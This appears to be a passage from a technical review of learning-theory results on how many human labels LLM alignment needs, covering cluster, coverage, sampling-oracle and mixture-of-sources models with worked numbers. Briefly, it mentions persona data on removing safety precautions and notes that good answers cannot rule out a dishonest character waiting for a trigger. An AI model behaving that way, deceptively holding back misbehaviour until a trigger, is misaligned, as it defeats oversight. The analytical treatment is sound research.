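for some unspecified constant c. For K = 10, this expression is negative until Q reaches about 160,000, or 3.2 million labels in total. At 875 prompts per cluster, the theorem as stated guarantees nothing. The appendix has a sharper formula, which becomes positive at about 640 prompts per cluster if Z = 1 and about 3,200 if Z = 4, as long as c is not too small. So the figure of 875 is defensible, but only when the values share almost no response tokens.

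The role of Q in the exponent is also misleading. In the appendix, the exponent depends on the width of the clusters, the dimension and Z, but not on the number of training examples. Im and Li get e^(−Q/45) by setting the width to the largest value they allow, 1/(32√Q), so a larger Q means tighter clusters. A real model's clusters have a fixed width, so collecting more labels would raise the bound through the factor Q². The theorem shows how tight the clusters must be for a given number of values, which is less useful to a developer deciding how many labels to collect.

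An extension in the appendix allows concept directions to be only approximately orthogonal, but the cosine of the angle between any two can be at most about 0.0026. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, which is too large. The extension therefore doesn't cover the dense packing of features that may let language models store so many concepts.

The restriction to fixed, single-token responses suits a dataset of statements to accept or reject, but not explanations of the Moon landing and volcanoes, which need different words even if the preferred style is the same. For longer responses, Im and Li derive a similar equation for each token, with extra terms that depend on the model's output probabilities, which change during training. Im and Li don't prove an error bound for these longer responses.

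### Measurements on persona statements

Im and Li checked their assumptions on Llama 3.1 8B's embeddings of the Anthropic persona statements. Embeddings of statements from different personas had a high average cosine similarity, which they take as confirmation of the shared component. After they subtracted this component, the average similarity between different personas was close to zero, as expected if the concept directions are orthogonal.

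The first result is evidence against the theorem as much as for it, because the shared component has to be at most half as long as the concept direction. That limits the similarity between personas to about 0.2, and a high similarity suggests that the shared component is much longer than half the concept direction. The second result is partly automatic, because subtracting the average from any large set of vectors makes their pairwise dot products average nearly zero.

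Im and Li also scaled the embeddings to an average length of 1 and measured how far each persona's embeddings were from their mean. The average squared distance was 0.227, which they call relatively small, and they consider a Gaussian distribution adequate. But the theorem requires a value of about 0.005 or less, so the measured value is over 40 times too large.

The clusters don't appear to be round either. For a Gaussian with equal spread in all 4,096 dimensions, an average squared distance of 0.227 would give a covariance matrix with a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of about 0.004. Im and Li measured 0.058, which is roughly what a spread concentrated in 15 dimensions would give. This could make learning easier than the theorem suggests, because far fewer dimensions would matter, or harder, if the statements vary most in the same directions that distinguish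 one value from another.

In a second set of experiments, Im and Li used DPO to train models on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas, with 90% of each persona's statements, and tested them on the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, the reward margin grew more slowly when there were more personas, whether they trained only the last layer or the whole network. This agrees with the rate of β²/K. The table shows how often two other base models were wrong on new statements after full fine-tuning.

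| Number of personas | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen3 8B Base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 5.6% | 18.3% |

A straight line relating the error to K has an R² (the share of the variation in the error that the line explains) of 0.97 for Llama, 0.95 for Mistral and 0.99 for Qwen. The theorem's bound is also proportional to K when Q is fixed. But a line through four points often fits well, and replacing K with log K gives an R² of 0.96 for both Mistral and Qwen.

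The choice of personas is another possible explanation. Im and Li drew a new random set for each K instead of adding personas to the previous set, so the larger sets may have happened to be harder. The single persona was support for rule utilitarianism, while the set of eight included two closely related personas that were both willing to misbehave for the sake of later goals. Im and Li also kept the number of statements per persona roughly fixed, so their experiments did not test the claim that this number must grow with log K.

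None of these checks included an untrained model for comparison. A network with random weights would probably also produce embeddings with a large shared component and nearly orthogonal remainders, because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The measurements therefore can't show that pretraining produced this structure.

### Noisy labels

Assuming perfect labels is unrealistic for human preferences. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) drop this assumption for a single pair of clusters. They place the embeddings on a sphere because the final embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same length, with a standard deviation below 1% of the average. Each cluster is concentrated around a mean direction, and a larger γ makes the cluster tighter. They then flip each label with probability ε.

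With N labels, the error stays below a constant times exp(−dγ²/(5(2+γ))) as long as ε is at most

1/2 − O( ((2+γ)/γ) · √(log N / N) )

Even a large share of wrong labels does little harm if there are enough labels and the clusters are well separated. If labels are flipped at a rate ε, the number we need is at least proportional to 1/(γ²(1−2ε)²), ignoring logarithms. Going from 10% to 40% wrong labels means we need 16 times as many. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 73% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each would be wrong about 16% of the time, and we would need only about 2.2 times as many labels as with perfect ones. The theorem has unspecified constants, so we can use it to calculate these ratios but not the actual number of labels.

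Im and Li tested this on two behaviours from the persona dataset, a desire to remove safety precautions and a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that can't communicate with or affect each other). They flipped up to half the labels before training, and measured separation as the distance between the average embeddings of the positive and the negative statements.

| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades |
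|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Wrong labels reduced accuracy less for the behaviour with the larger separation. For both behaviours, the instruction-tuned model was the most robust to wrong labels and the 3-billion-parameter model was the least. These results are good evidence that the starting model's geometry affects how useful a given set of labels is. They don't isolate the effect of pretraining, though, because the first two models differ in size and the third got its extra separation from post-training.

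The same measurements cast doubt on tight clusters. The embeddings have an average length of 139.6 and an average cosine similarity of 0.956 with their cluster's mean, so a typical embedding is about 41 units from the line through that mean. If the separations use the same scale, which the paper doesn't state, the two centres are only 5 or 18 units apart in Llama 3.1 8B. The clusters would then be broad, overlapping almost completely in most directions and slightly offset in one. A linear classifier could still separate them along that direction, but copying the label of the nearest example would work poorly. This would fit the linear representation hypothesis much better than the cluster assumption.

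### Prototypes shared between people

Im and Li group prompts, but we can also group people. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) model users who disagree about the same answers. They assume that each user's preferences are a weighted average of K prototypes. One prototype might be a preference for short, plain answers and another a preference for full technical detail, and a user's weights might be 70% on the first and 30% on the second. In one version of the model, an answer's reward depends on how close it is to the user's ideal point in a learnt space. All users share the prototypes and the space, so the model only has to learn K weights for a new user.

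Suppose there are N users who each make m comparisons, and embeddings have D dimensions. For a version in which the learnt map is linear, Chen and colleagues prove that the excess error on new comparisons from the same users is of order

√( (D² + KD + KN) / (Nm) )

When N is at least about D², the bound becomes √(K/m), so the number of comparisons needed per user depends on the number of prototypes instead of the number of dimensions. But learning the shared part takes data from many users. With 4,096 dimensions, D² is about 17 million users, so the total number of comparisons is very large even though each user provides fewer. Smaller embeddings need fewer users, and the bound may also be pessimistic.

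On a set of Reddit summaries, PAL predicted the preferences of new users with 91.6% accuracy after 10 comparisons from each, while a personalised form of DPO reached about 55%. This was an easy test for PAL, because the users fell into just two groups, one preferring longer summaries and the other shorter ones. A version of PAL that kept its pretrained encoder frozen reached only 74.7%, which suggests that the pretrained features were not well suited to even this preference.

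Real preference datasets may not have much group structure. On a dataset of human choices between generated images, PAL beat earlier models even with a single prototype. Chen and colleagues suspect that strict instructions to labellers make such datasets more uniform than people are. They also note that PAL can't represent a user whose preferences lie outside the range spanned by the prototypes.

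### Smooth preferences without groups

A person's preferences might also vary gradually, without forming groups. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) assume that each user's preferences lie on a low-dimensional manifold, meaning that a few coordinates describe them. For example, a user could move along one coordinate from cautious to adventurous depending on the situation. They also assume that the model's loss differs between two preferences by at most a constant L times the distance between them.

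If M example preferences cover the manifold so that none of its points is more than ε from an example, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst expected loss on the manifold is at most

(largest average loss on any example preference) + Lε + √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )

where n is the number of test cases for each example preference. With M = 100 and δ = 0.05, we need about 415 cases for each to bring the last term down to 0.1. This number grows with log M, just as the labels per cluster grow with log K. But M itself can grow very quickly. On a manifold with five dimensions, halving ε takes about 32 times as many example preferences.

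The bound has no term for the model's flexibility, so it applies only if the n cases were not used in training. It therefore indicates how many labels are needed to check a trained model, not to train one.

Smoothness is also a weaker assumption than clustering. *A Simple Algorithm for Semi-supervised Learning with Improved Generalization Error Bound* (2012) notes that, for ordinary classification and regression, assuming the inputs lie on a manifold does not by itself improve the error bounds of supervised learning. Clusters help because a single label determines the answer for a whole region. On a smooth manifold, a label becomes less informative about points farther away, and we can't tell how quickly without a value for L.

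Wang and colleagues train on pairs of opposing preferences for the same scenario, so that any preference between the two is at most half the distance between them from the nearer one. On their dataset of value conflicts, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct chose the right option 85% of the time for the preference it had trained on, but only 35% of the time for the opposite one. Trained on pairs, it reached 88% and 82%. The benefit of extra data began to level off after about 1,000 examples. All the models in these experiments had already been through post-training, so that figure shows how little data an aligned model needs to adapt to a particular person, and the earlier alignment data may partly explain why so few examples were enough.

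## Assuming the pretrained model already produces good answers often enough

If a base model already gives a plain explanation of the Moon landing once in every hundred attempts, post-training only has to make that answer more common. We can study coverage of this kind using only the model's output probabilities, whereas theories based on features or clusters need a claim about its embeddings.

Good coverage reduces the number of model samples needed to find a good answer, which saves only computing time. Whether it also reduces the number of human labels, which take a person's time, depends on how the learner chooses which answers to label.

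### Reweighting the reference model

The exact solution behind DPO is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β). To see why no other model does better, take the RLHF objective for a single prompt:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where both sums run over all responses y. Let π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z be the reweighted model, where Z again makes the probabilities sum to one. If we use this equation to replace r(y) in the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel and we get

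β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so the reweighted model is the unique optimum.

Suppose the plain Moon answer gets a reward of 1 and every other answer gets 0. The table shows how often the best model gives the plain answer.

| Probability of the plain answer under the reference model | Best model, β = 0.2 | Best model, β = 0.1 |
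|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% |

The reward is the same in every row, so the differences between rows come only from coverage. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, no response can become more than exp(R_max/β) times as likely as it was. With R_max = 1, that limit is about 148 times for β = 0.2 and 22,000 times for β = 0.1. Lowering β can make up for poor coverage, but it also increases the effect of errors in the reward.

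In this formula, the reward and the reference model determine the best model, so we need labels only to estimate the reward.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses coverage without changing any weights. We sample N responses from the model, score each one and return the highest-scoring one. If each response is good with probability p, at least one is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p = 1%, this probability is 63% for 100 responses and 95% for 300. When p = 0.01%, reaching 95% takes about 30,000 responses.

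The number of human labels needed depends on how we score the samples. If people had to judge every sample, 300 samples for one prompt would require 300 judgements. A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, so that search needs no human labels. For tone or helpfulness, a reward model trained on preference pairs can score as many samples as we like, but a longer search is more likely to find an answer that the reward model scores too highly, as in the four-response example from Zhu and colleagues.

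Coverage comes from pretraining. An untrained network that gives 50,000 tokens nearly equal probabilities would write a particular 30-token answer about once in 10^141 attempts. Even if trillions of wordings were acceptable, sampling would practically never find one.

### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, extend this idea from one answer to a whole range of prompts. Let π be a target model that writes good answers and π̂ the pretrained model. Their coverage profile is

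Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = P( π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N )

where x is a random prompt and y is the target model's answer to it. This is the share of the target's answers that are at least N times less likely under the pretrained model. Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage.

Suppose there are four equally common prompts, each with one good answer that the target always gives. The pretrained model gives these answers probabilities of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.001%, so the ratios of the target's probability to the pretrained model's are 10, 100, 1,000 and 100,000. Cov_500 is then 50% and Cov_5,000 is 25%. With 500 samples per prompt, Best-of-N nearly always solves the first two prompts, solves the third 39% of the time and almost never solves the fourth.

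If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and Cov_M is at most 50%, then 2M ln(1/ε) samples are enough to bring the expected reward within Cov_M + ε of the target's. With M = 5,000 and ε = 0.05, this gives about 30,000 samples and a shortfall of at most 30%, though the actual shortfall in the example would be about 19%.

Chen and colleagues also prove a converse. For any N of at least 2, there is a reward for which Best-of-N falls short of the target by at least half of Cov_2N. The proof uses a reward of 1 for answers that are too rare under the pretrained model and 0 for all others. Good coverage in this sense is therefore necessary for a guarantee that holds for every reward, but a particular task may not need it. The profile compares exact wordings, and a plain explanation of the Moon landing can be worded in thousands of ways, so a model might rarely write the target's version and still often write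 a good one.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the profile may be too conservative, and suggest a weaker condition for tasks where only the final answer matters. They also cite evidence that Best-of-N results indicate how well a model will do after reinforcement learning, but say the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning are still unclear.

### From next-token prediction to coverage

Pretraining doesn't optimise coverage directly, and models with equal pretraining loss can differ in how useful they are afterwards. A low enough divergence from the distribution of the training text does guarantee good coverage of that distribution, however. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of log(π/π̂), and the coverage profile is how often this quantity reaches log N. A low average limits how often it can be large, which leads to the bound

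Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) ≤ KL(π ‖ π̂) / (ln N − 1)

Ignoring the −1, reaching an error of ε takes about exp(KL/ε) samples per prompt. For a KL divergence of 1 and an error of 0.1, that is e^10, or about 22,000 samples. Including the −1 raises it to e^11, or about 60,000.

The divergence here covers a whole response, so it usually grows with length. If the model loses 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 1 and a 1,000-token answer has a divergence of 10. For the longer answer, the formula requires e^100 samples, or more than 10^43. Chen and colleagues show that this growth can be unavoidable even in a model with a single parameter. With n training texts of H tokens each, any method of choosing that parameter can have at least a 25% chance of producing a divergence of H/(4n) or more.

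Coverage can still be good when the divergence is huge. Suppose 0.01% of texts are of an unusual kind and none of them is in the training set. The model that fits the training set best gives these texts a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite. But Cov_N is 0.01% for every N, because the model covers everything else. This is reassuring about average performance, but rare cases are still a worry. For example, if the unusual texts are the only ones that show how to handle a dangerous request, reweighting can't recover that answer because its probability is zero.

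The main theorem in *The Coverage Principle* generalises this example. Suppose a candidate model assigns 5% of texts probabilities at least 1,000 times too low. A corpus of 10,000 texts would contain about 500 of these, and each would lower the candidate's log-likelihood by at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9, relative to the true distribution. The candidate could make up this total loss of about 3,450 on the remaining texts only by chance, because no model predicts better than the true distribution on average. Maximum-likelihood training therefore rejects this candidate, unless there are so many candidates that one of them fits the remaining texts well enough by chance.

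For a finite set of candidate models Π, the theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, Cov_N is at most a constant times ln(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of pretraining texts. The length of the texts doesn't appear explicitly in this bound, and the texts need no human labels.

This bound has the same weakness as the finite-class bound for preference pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model has ln|Π| of about 8.9 × 10^10 if we count every setting of its weights. The 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 8B would make 15 billion texts of 1,000 tokens each, so the ratio of ln|Π| to the number of texts is about 6 and the bound is vacuous. The full theorem allows a coarser count that treats similar models as one, which could be much smaller, but Chen and colleagues call such counts conservative by modern standards.

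The theorem also assumes that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. In a simplified model with fixed features, plain stochastic gradient descent can give coverage errors that grow in proportion to text length. Normalising the size of each update removes this dependence. Chen and colleagues suspect that Adam, a common optimiser that does something similar, has the same benefit, but they haven't proved it. Length can also matter for exact maximum likelihood when the model has very many features. The error then depends on how many tokens are hard to predict from the preceding text, which in the worst case could be all of them.

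### Finding paths through graphs

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers that find paths through graphs. Each prompt lists a graph's links, a start and a target, and the model has to output a path from the start to the target. The researchers knew the exact probabilities used to generate the training data, so they could calculate the divergence and the coverage profile.

In one experiment, every graph had four valid paths, and the training data used only one of them. A rule based on odd and even numbers picked the path for 90% of graphs, and the opposite rule picked it for the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but doing so was too hard for the model. The researchers first trained the model on an equal mix of these two kinds and a third kind with randomly chosen paths, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mix.

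During fine-tuning, the divergence kept falling, but coverage improved at first and then got worse. The two measures predicted Best-of-N success about equally well for small N, but coverage was the better predictor for large N.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen in a hypothetical model that can't distinguish the two kinds of graph and follows one of the two rules at random.

| How often the model follows the common rule | Divergence | Success with 1 sample | Success with 8 samples |
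|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 82% | 95.7% |

The second model has a lower divergence and does better with one attempt, but it does worse on the rarer graphs and worse overall with eight attempts. Supervised fine-tuning could harm a language model in the same way if it makes common answers more likely and makes answers that only a minority of prompts need less likely. Chen and colleagues therefore propose choosing between saved versions of a model by comparing their coverage. In this experiment, their method selected a better version for Best-of-N than choosing the one with the lowest divergence did.

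A second experiment varied the path length, using graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Of these graphs, 94% had only one valid path, 5% followed a rule that the model couldn't learn from the available data, and 1% used random choices. Divergence at the end of training rose in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed about the same. This agrees with the theory, but the researchers designed the task to produce such a difference. The unlearnable graphs were always 5% of the data, so the share of failures stayed constant while each failure added more divergence as paths got longer.

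These experiments are good evidence that a lower training loss can come with worse coverage. They don't involve human preferences, and they don't test whether better coverage reduces the number of labels needed.

### What the corpus has to contain

The theory links the model to its training corpus, and two of its assumptions matter a lot for alignment. One is realisability, here meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces the corpus's distribution exactly. This is unlikely for web text. Chen and colleagues relax the assumption in some cases, and their method for comparing saved models doesn't need it.

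The other assumption is that the corpus already covers the task. If 10% of responses under the corpus distribution are good, an error of ε in covering the corpus becomes an error of 10ε on the task. If only one response in 1,000 is good, it becomes 1,000ε, so keeping the task error to 10% would require the model to miss at most 0.01% of the corpus. The theorem shows how a model can learn good answers from its training text, but not whether the text contains enough of them.

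The web certainly contains explanations for children, but the assumption depends on how often they follow a request like the Moon prompt. GPT-3's tendency to write about gravity and relativity suggests that this isn't very often. Changing the prompt can make good answers more likely, which may be why URIAL's three examples had such a large effect on base models. The assumption is harder to accept for behaviour that hardly anyone has written about, such as how an AI system should respond to being shut down.

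Nobody can calculate the coverage profile for real pretraining, because the true probabilities of web text are unknown. But we can measure Best-of-N success by drawing samples and checking them, so we can track it over pretraining and test whether fewer labels are needed as it improves.

### Counting labels and samples separately

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analyse a learner that can ask for feedback during training. They conclude that coverage is "not necessary for data efficiency" but limits how fast any such learner can run.

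Foster and colleagues represent the model as a sampling oracle, which takes a prompt and returns one sampled response with its features. The weak oracle samples only from the reference model, while the strong oracle can also sample from any reweighted version of it. The learner can't list all possible responses, and it has access to the features only of responses it has already sampled. It can query the reward of a sampled response, which could come from a person or from a program such as a proof checker. Foster and colleagues count these reward queries separately from the samples. They assume that the reward is linear in d features, as in the theory of fixed features, so the best model is the reference model reweighted by exp(θ·φ/β).

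They measure coverage by C, the largest value of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and responses. C is at most exp(R_max/β). Their running-time theorem shows that when R_max = 1, a learner must either ask for the rewards of at least an eighth of all possible responses or draw a number of samples proportional to the smallest of C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2).

The proof uses one prompt with a single good response among many worthless ones. The base model almost always writes the same worthless response. The learner can either sample until the good response appears, which takes about C attempts, or guess the reward weights, which takes a number of guesses exponential in d. One label is enough to identify the good response once it appears, but the search is slow because good samples are rare.

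The lower bound is weak unless β is small. For β = 0.1, the middle quantity is about 148, so the lower bound is at most a constant times 148 samples. For β = 0.05, the middle quantity is about 22,000.

The effect of coverage on the number of labels depends on the method. The table gives the main dependence for each method, omitting constants and logarithms, where ε is the target error.

| Method | Reward labels | Samples from the model |
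|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, which labels two samples from the current model each round | At least C in the worst case | Same as labels |
| XPO, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar responses | d²/ε², whatever C is | Two per round, but no known fast way to compute the updates |
| SpannerSampling, the new algorithm | R_max² d² / (β · min(ε, β)), whatever C is | C · (R_max²/β²) · labels² |
| Learning from a fixed set of labelled responses | At least proportional to C | None beyond the original responses |

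SpannerSampling saves labels by requesting rewards for only some of the many response pairs it draws from the reference model. It compares the two feature vectors in each pair and discards the pair if their difference points in a direction that earlier labels already cover well. Otherwise, it requests both rewards. There are only d independent directions, so it soon needs no more labels of this kind, however many more samples it draws.

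The algorithm then estimates the reward and uses it to reweight the reference model by rejection sampling. It draws responses from the reference model and keeps each one with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). Where the features are still uncertain, it ignores the estimated reward so that a lucky label can't misdirect the search. It then gets rewards for the new responses, updates its estimate and repeats.

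"Data-efficient" in this theory means that the number of labels grows no faster than a polynomial in d, which can still be a lot. With R_max = 1 and ε = β = 0.1, the formula gives 40,000 labels for 20 features but 1.7 billion for 4,096. The formula for samples gives 1.6 × 10^13 for 20 features and C = 100. Constants could change these figures considerably. Using preference pairs instead of numerical rewards also multiplies the number of labels by up to exp(R_max), which is 2.7 for R_max = 1 and 148 for R_max = 5.

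An algorithm seems to need extra sampling to run fast with few labels. Assuming a widely used conjecture about computational difficulty, Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do both if it collects labels only on responses sampled directly from reweighted models of the form above. This limit applies to XPO and similar changes to the DPO loss. SpannerSampling avoids it because it filters the samples before asking for labels.

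Coverage of individual tokens can be much better than coverage of whole responses. If the best model makes each token at most twice as likely as the reference model does, a 100-token response can be up to 2^100 times as likely. Foster and colleagues further assume that a linear reweighting at each token can represent the best model, and give an algorithm whose running time depends on the factor of 2 instead of 2^100. The algorithm explores parts of a response instead of always restarting from the prompt.

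These results suggest looking to the features to explain why alignment needs few labels. In the two label-efficient methods, the number of labels grows with d and doesn't depend on C. With SpannerSampling, worse coverage means more samples but no more labels. A pretrained model could have excellent coverage and still need many labels because its useful features are spread over thousands of dimensions. Coverage alone explains a low label count only for methods that don't choose carefully what to label, which include the usual methods.

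The sampling oracle also leaves out demonstrations. A person who writes a plain answer about the Moon gives the learner a good response that it might otherwise need thousands of samples to find. This may partly explain why, in *Balancing the Budget*, preference pairs barely improved a base model's mathematics until it had trained on some demonstrations.

### Learning from a fixed set of pairs

Standard DPO uses preference pairs that someone has already collected, so it can't ask for labels on new responses. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives a bound for this case. A model μ writes the two responses in each pair, and μ could be the reference model or any other model. A target model π* represents perfect alignment, and labellers prefer response a to response b with probability

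π*(a|x)^γ / (π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ)

This is a Bradley-Terry model with the reward γ log π*(y|x), so a larger γ makes the labels more decisive.

Each candidate model π in a finite class Π implies a reward in the same way. We can compare it with the true reward after subtracting each one's average over μ's responses to the prompt. The coverage coefficient C_Π is the smallest number for which every candidate satisfies

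average squared error on π*'s responses ≤ C_Π · average squared error on μ's responses

If C_Π is small, a reward that is accurate on the labelled responses must also be accurate on the responses we want the model to write. If the rewards are bounded and π* belongs to Π, the candidate that fits n pairs best satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

KL(π* ‖ π̂) ≤ constant · (C_Π/γ²) · ln(|Π|/δ) / n

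In this setting, the number of human labels needed is proportional to the coverage, C_Π. Suppose Π has 2^4358 members, as many as there were short programs in the earlier bound. With γ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a constant of 1, reaching a divergence of 0.1 takes about 30,000 labelled pairs if C_Π = 1 and 3 million if C_Π = 100. The true constant depends on the range of the rewards, so these figures show only how the number of pairs scales with C_Π.

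Unlike a ratio of probabilities, C_Π can be finite even if μ never produces some of the target's responses, because the candidates' rewards for different responses may be related. If every candidate rewards plainness in the same way on all topics, comparisons of responses about volcanoes can be used to estimate how much plainness matters in responses about the Moon. If the candidates can score each response independently, a response missing from the data can have any reward. Good features therefore help provide the coverage that a fixed dataset needs.

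Pretraining affects this theorem's bound only if the pretrained model wrote the labelled responses or determines which candidates belong to Π. The version with the proof sets the penalty for leaving the reference model to zero, and *Beyond RLHF* leaves to future work whether a well-aligned starting model improves the guarantee. Many preference datasets also contain responses from other models. In those cases, the relevant coverage is a property of the dataset and is weak evidence about the base model.

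Ordinary DPO may need particularly good coverage. *Beyond RLHF* cites earlier work showing that DPO can make a model write responses that the reference model would never have written, because its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset. The RLHF objective discourages this with an explicit penalty on the model's own samples. Sampling new responses needs no human labels if a reward model scores them, so extra computation can partly make up for gaps in a fixed dataset, as long as the reward model scores the new responses accurately.

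### Low logit rank

We can also describe a model by patterns in its outputs across prompts. These outputs can be arranged in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible continuation. The entries are the model's logits, which are its log-probabilities for the next token up to a constant. The model has low logit rank if a few rows are enough to reconstruct all the others as weighted sums. For example, the row for the Moon prompt might be half the row for a volcano prompt plus half the row for a prompt about rockets. We could then use the model's outputs on the other two prompts to predict how it would continue the Moon prompt.

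Low rank is expected for single next tokens. A typical model calculates the logits of perhaps 100,000 tokens from a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, so the table can't have a rank much above 4,096. With longer continuations, each column can start from a different hidden state, so the architecture no longer guarantees low rank.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) studies the larger table in real models and introduces Lingen, a method that uses the table's structure to generate text. In the paper's examples, Lingen's text reads well and fits the prompt. A version that uses only the single-token table usually gets the first token or first few tokens right but soon becomes incoherent. This suggests that the larger table has a regularity that matters for whole passages, although a handful of examples can't show how accurate the reconstruction is.

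*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) studies a learning problem that assumes the same property. The learner can request approximate log-probabilities from a model of logit rank d and must build a copy whose output distribution is close to the model's. It represents the copy using a limited set of prefixes for each position, generally somewhat more than d of them. The learner queries only the model, so it needs no human labels.

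Low logit rank has a big advantage over the distance to the minimum possible loss as an assumption about pretrained models, because researchers can estimate it from a model's outputs. They could also compare trained and untrained networks with the same architecture to see whether pretraining produces low rank. If the reference model and the aligned model both have rank at most d, the difference between their logit tables has rank at most 2d, which might eventually help limit the number of labels alignment needs.

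That would still require an assumption about preferences. Low rank means that a model's responses to different prompts are related in a simple way, whether or not any of them are good. For example, a model that gave the same lecture on relativity after every prompt would have a logit rank of 1.

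## Assuming the pretrained model is a mixture of sources

The last candidate explanation is that a base model has learnt to imitate many kinds of author or character, since knowing who wrote a page helps to predict how it continues. Alignment data may only need to indicate which of them should answer. A plain explanation of the Moon landing would be evidence that a primary-school teacher should answer, and that teacher probably explains volcanoes well too, so feedback on one prompt would improve the answers to many others.

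### Thirty-seven examples

We can write the model's probability of response y to prompt x as a weighted sum over K sources, where a source is a kind of author or character:

p(y|x) = w₁ p₁(y|x) + … + w_K p_K(y|x)

Here p_k describes how source k responds, and the weights add up to one. Before any alignment data, w_k is the prior probability of source k. After n examples, Bayes' rule makes its new weight proportional to

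w_k · p_k(y₁|x₁) · … · p_k(yₙ|xₙ)

To compare the wanted source a with a rival b, we take the logarithm of the ratio of their weights:

ln(odds after n examples) = ln(w_a/w_b) + Σᵢ ln( p_a(yᵢ|xᵢ) / p_b(yᵢ|xᵢ) )

Suppose the prior odds of the wanted source are one in a million and each example favours it by 0.5 nats on average. The log odds start at −13.8. A probability of 99% means odds of 99 to 1, or log odds of 4.6, so the examples have to provide 18.4 nats, which takes about 37 of them. If the evidence per example has a standard deviation of 1 nat, 37 examples are enough only about half the time, and a 95% chance of reaching 99% takes 63.

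The table shows how the number changes with the kind of data, for the same prior odds and the same target.

| Kind of example | Average evidence | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100-token demonstration, 0.05 nats per token | 5 nats | 4 |
| Preference label that the wanted source predicts 90% of the time and the rival 50% | 0.37 nats | About 50 |
| Preference label that the wanted source predicts 90% of the time and the rival 80% | 0.037 nats | About 500 |
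| Answer that both sources are equally likely to give | 0 | No number is enough |

The last row shows why ordinary good answers can't rule out a dishonest character who waits for a trigger.

The prior has surprisingly little effect on the number of examples required. With prior odds of one in a billion, the original case requires 51 examples instead of 37, and each further tenfold reduction in the odds adds about five. But a source with a prior weight of zero stays at zero however many examples there are. The number of parameters doesn't enter the calculation. A prior of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits, and each bit takes 1.4 examples here, compared with about 139 labels in the finite-class bound at 5% precision. Fewer are needed here because we assume that one source is exactly right and that the others differ from it noticeably.

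### Concepts hidden in a prompt

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses a mixture to explain how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. For example, if the prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

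In their theory, every pretraining document begins with the random choice of a hidden concept, such as the usual order of facts in a short biography. A hidden Markov model for that concept then generates the words. A model that predicts such documents perfectly has to average over the concepts:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

A prompt with n examples multiplies the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right one by exp(n · rₙ(θ)), where rₙ(θ) is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If rₙ(θ) converges to a negative value, the wrong concept's share approaches zero as n grows.

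Prompts contain jumps that are rare in natural text, such as from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a biography, and these jumps can favour the wrong concept. The theorem therefore requires the total evidence across each example's tokens to exceed the error introduced by the jumps. Under that condition, the predictions become as accurate as possible as the number of examples, n, goes to infinity, but the theorem doesn't establish how many examples are enough. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) keeps the mixture of hidden Markov models but describes in-context learning as a form of kernel regression.

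Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It didn't rise when the pretraining data contained only one concept. It also didn't rise when the prompts used concepts absent from pretraining, as we would expect if those concepts had zero weight in the mixture.

Other results fit exact Bayesian inference less well. Exact inference depends only on the distribution of the data, so two networks that predict the data equally well should also learn equally well from a prompt. In one setting, an LSTM (an older recurrent network) reached 96% accuracy and a 16-layer transformer reached 85%, although the transformer's pretraining loss was slightly lower. Reordering four examples in the prompt also changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.

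### An aligned part and an unaligned part

Alignment theories often reduce the mixture to two components. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from the sources of the training text and group them by behaviour:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

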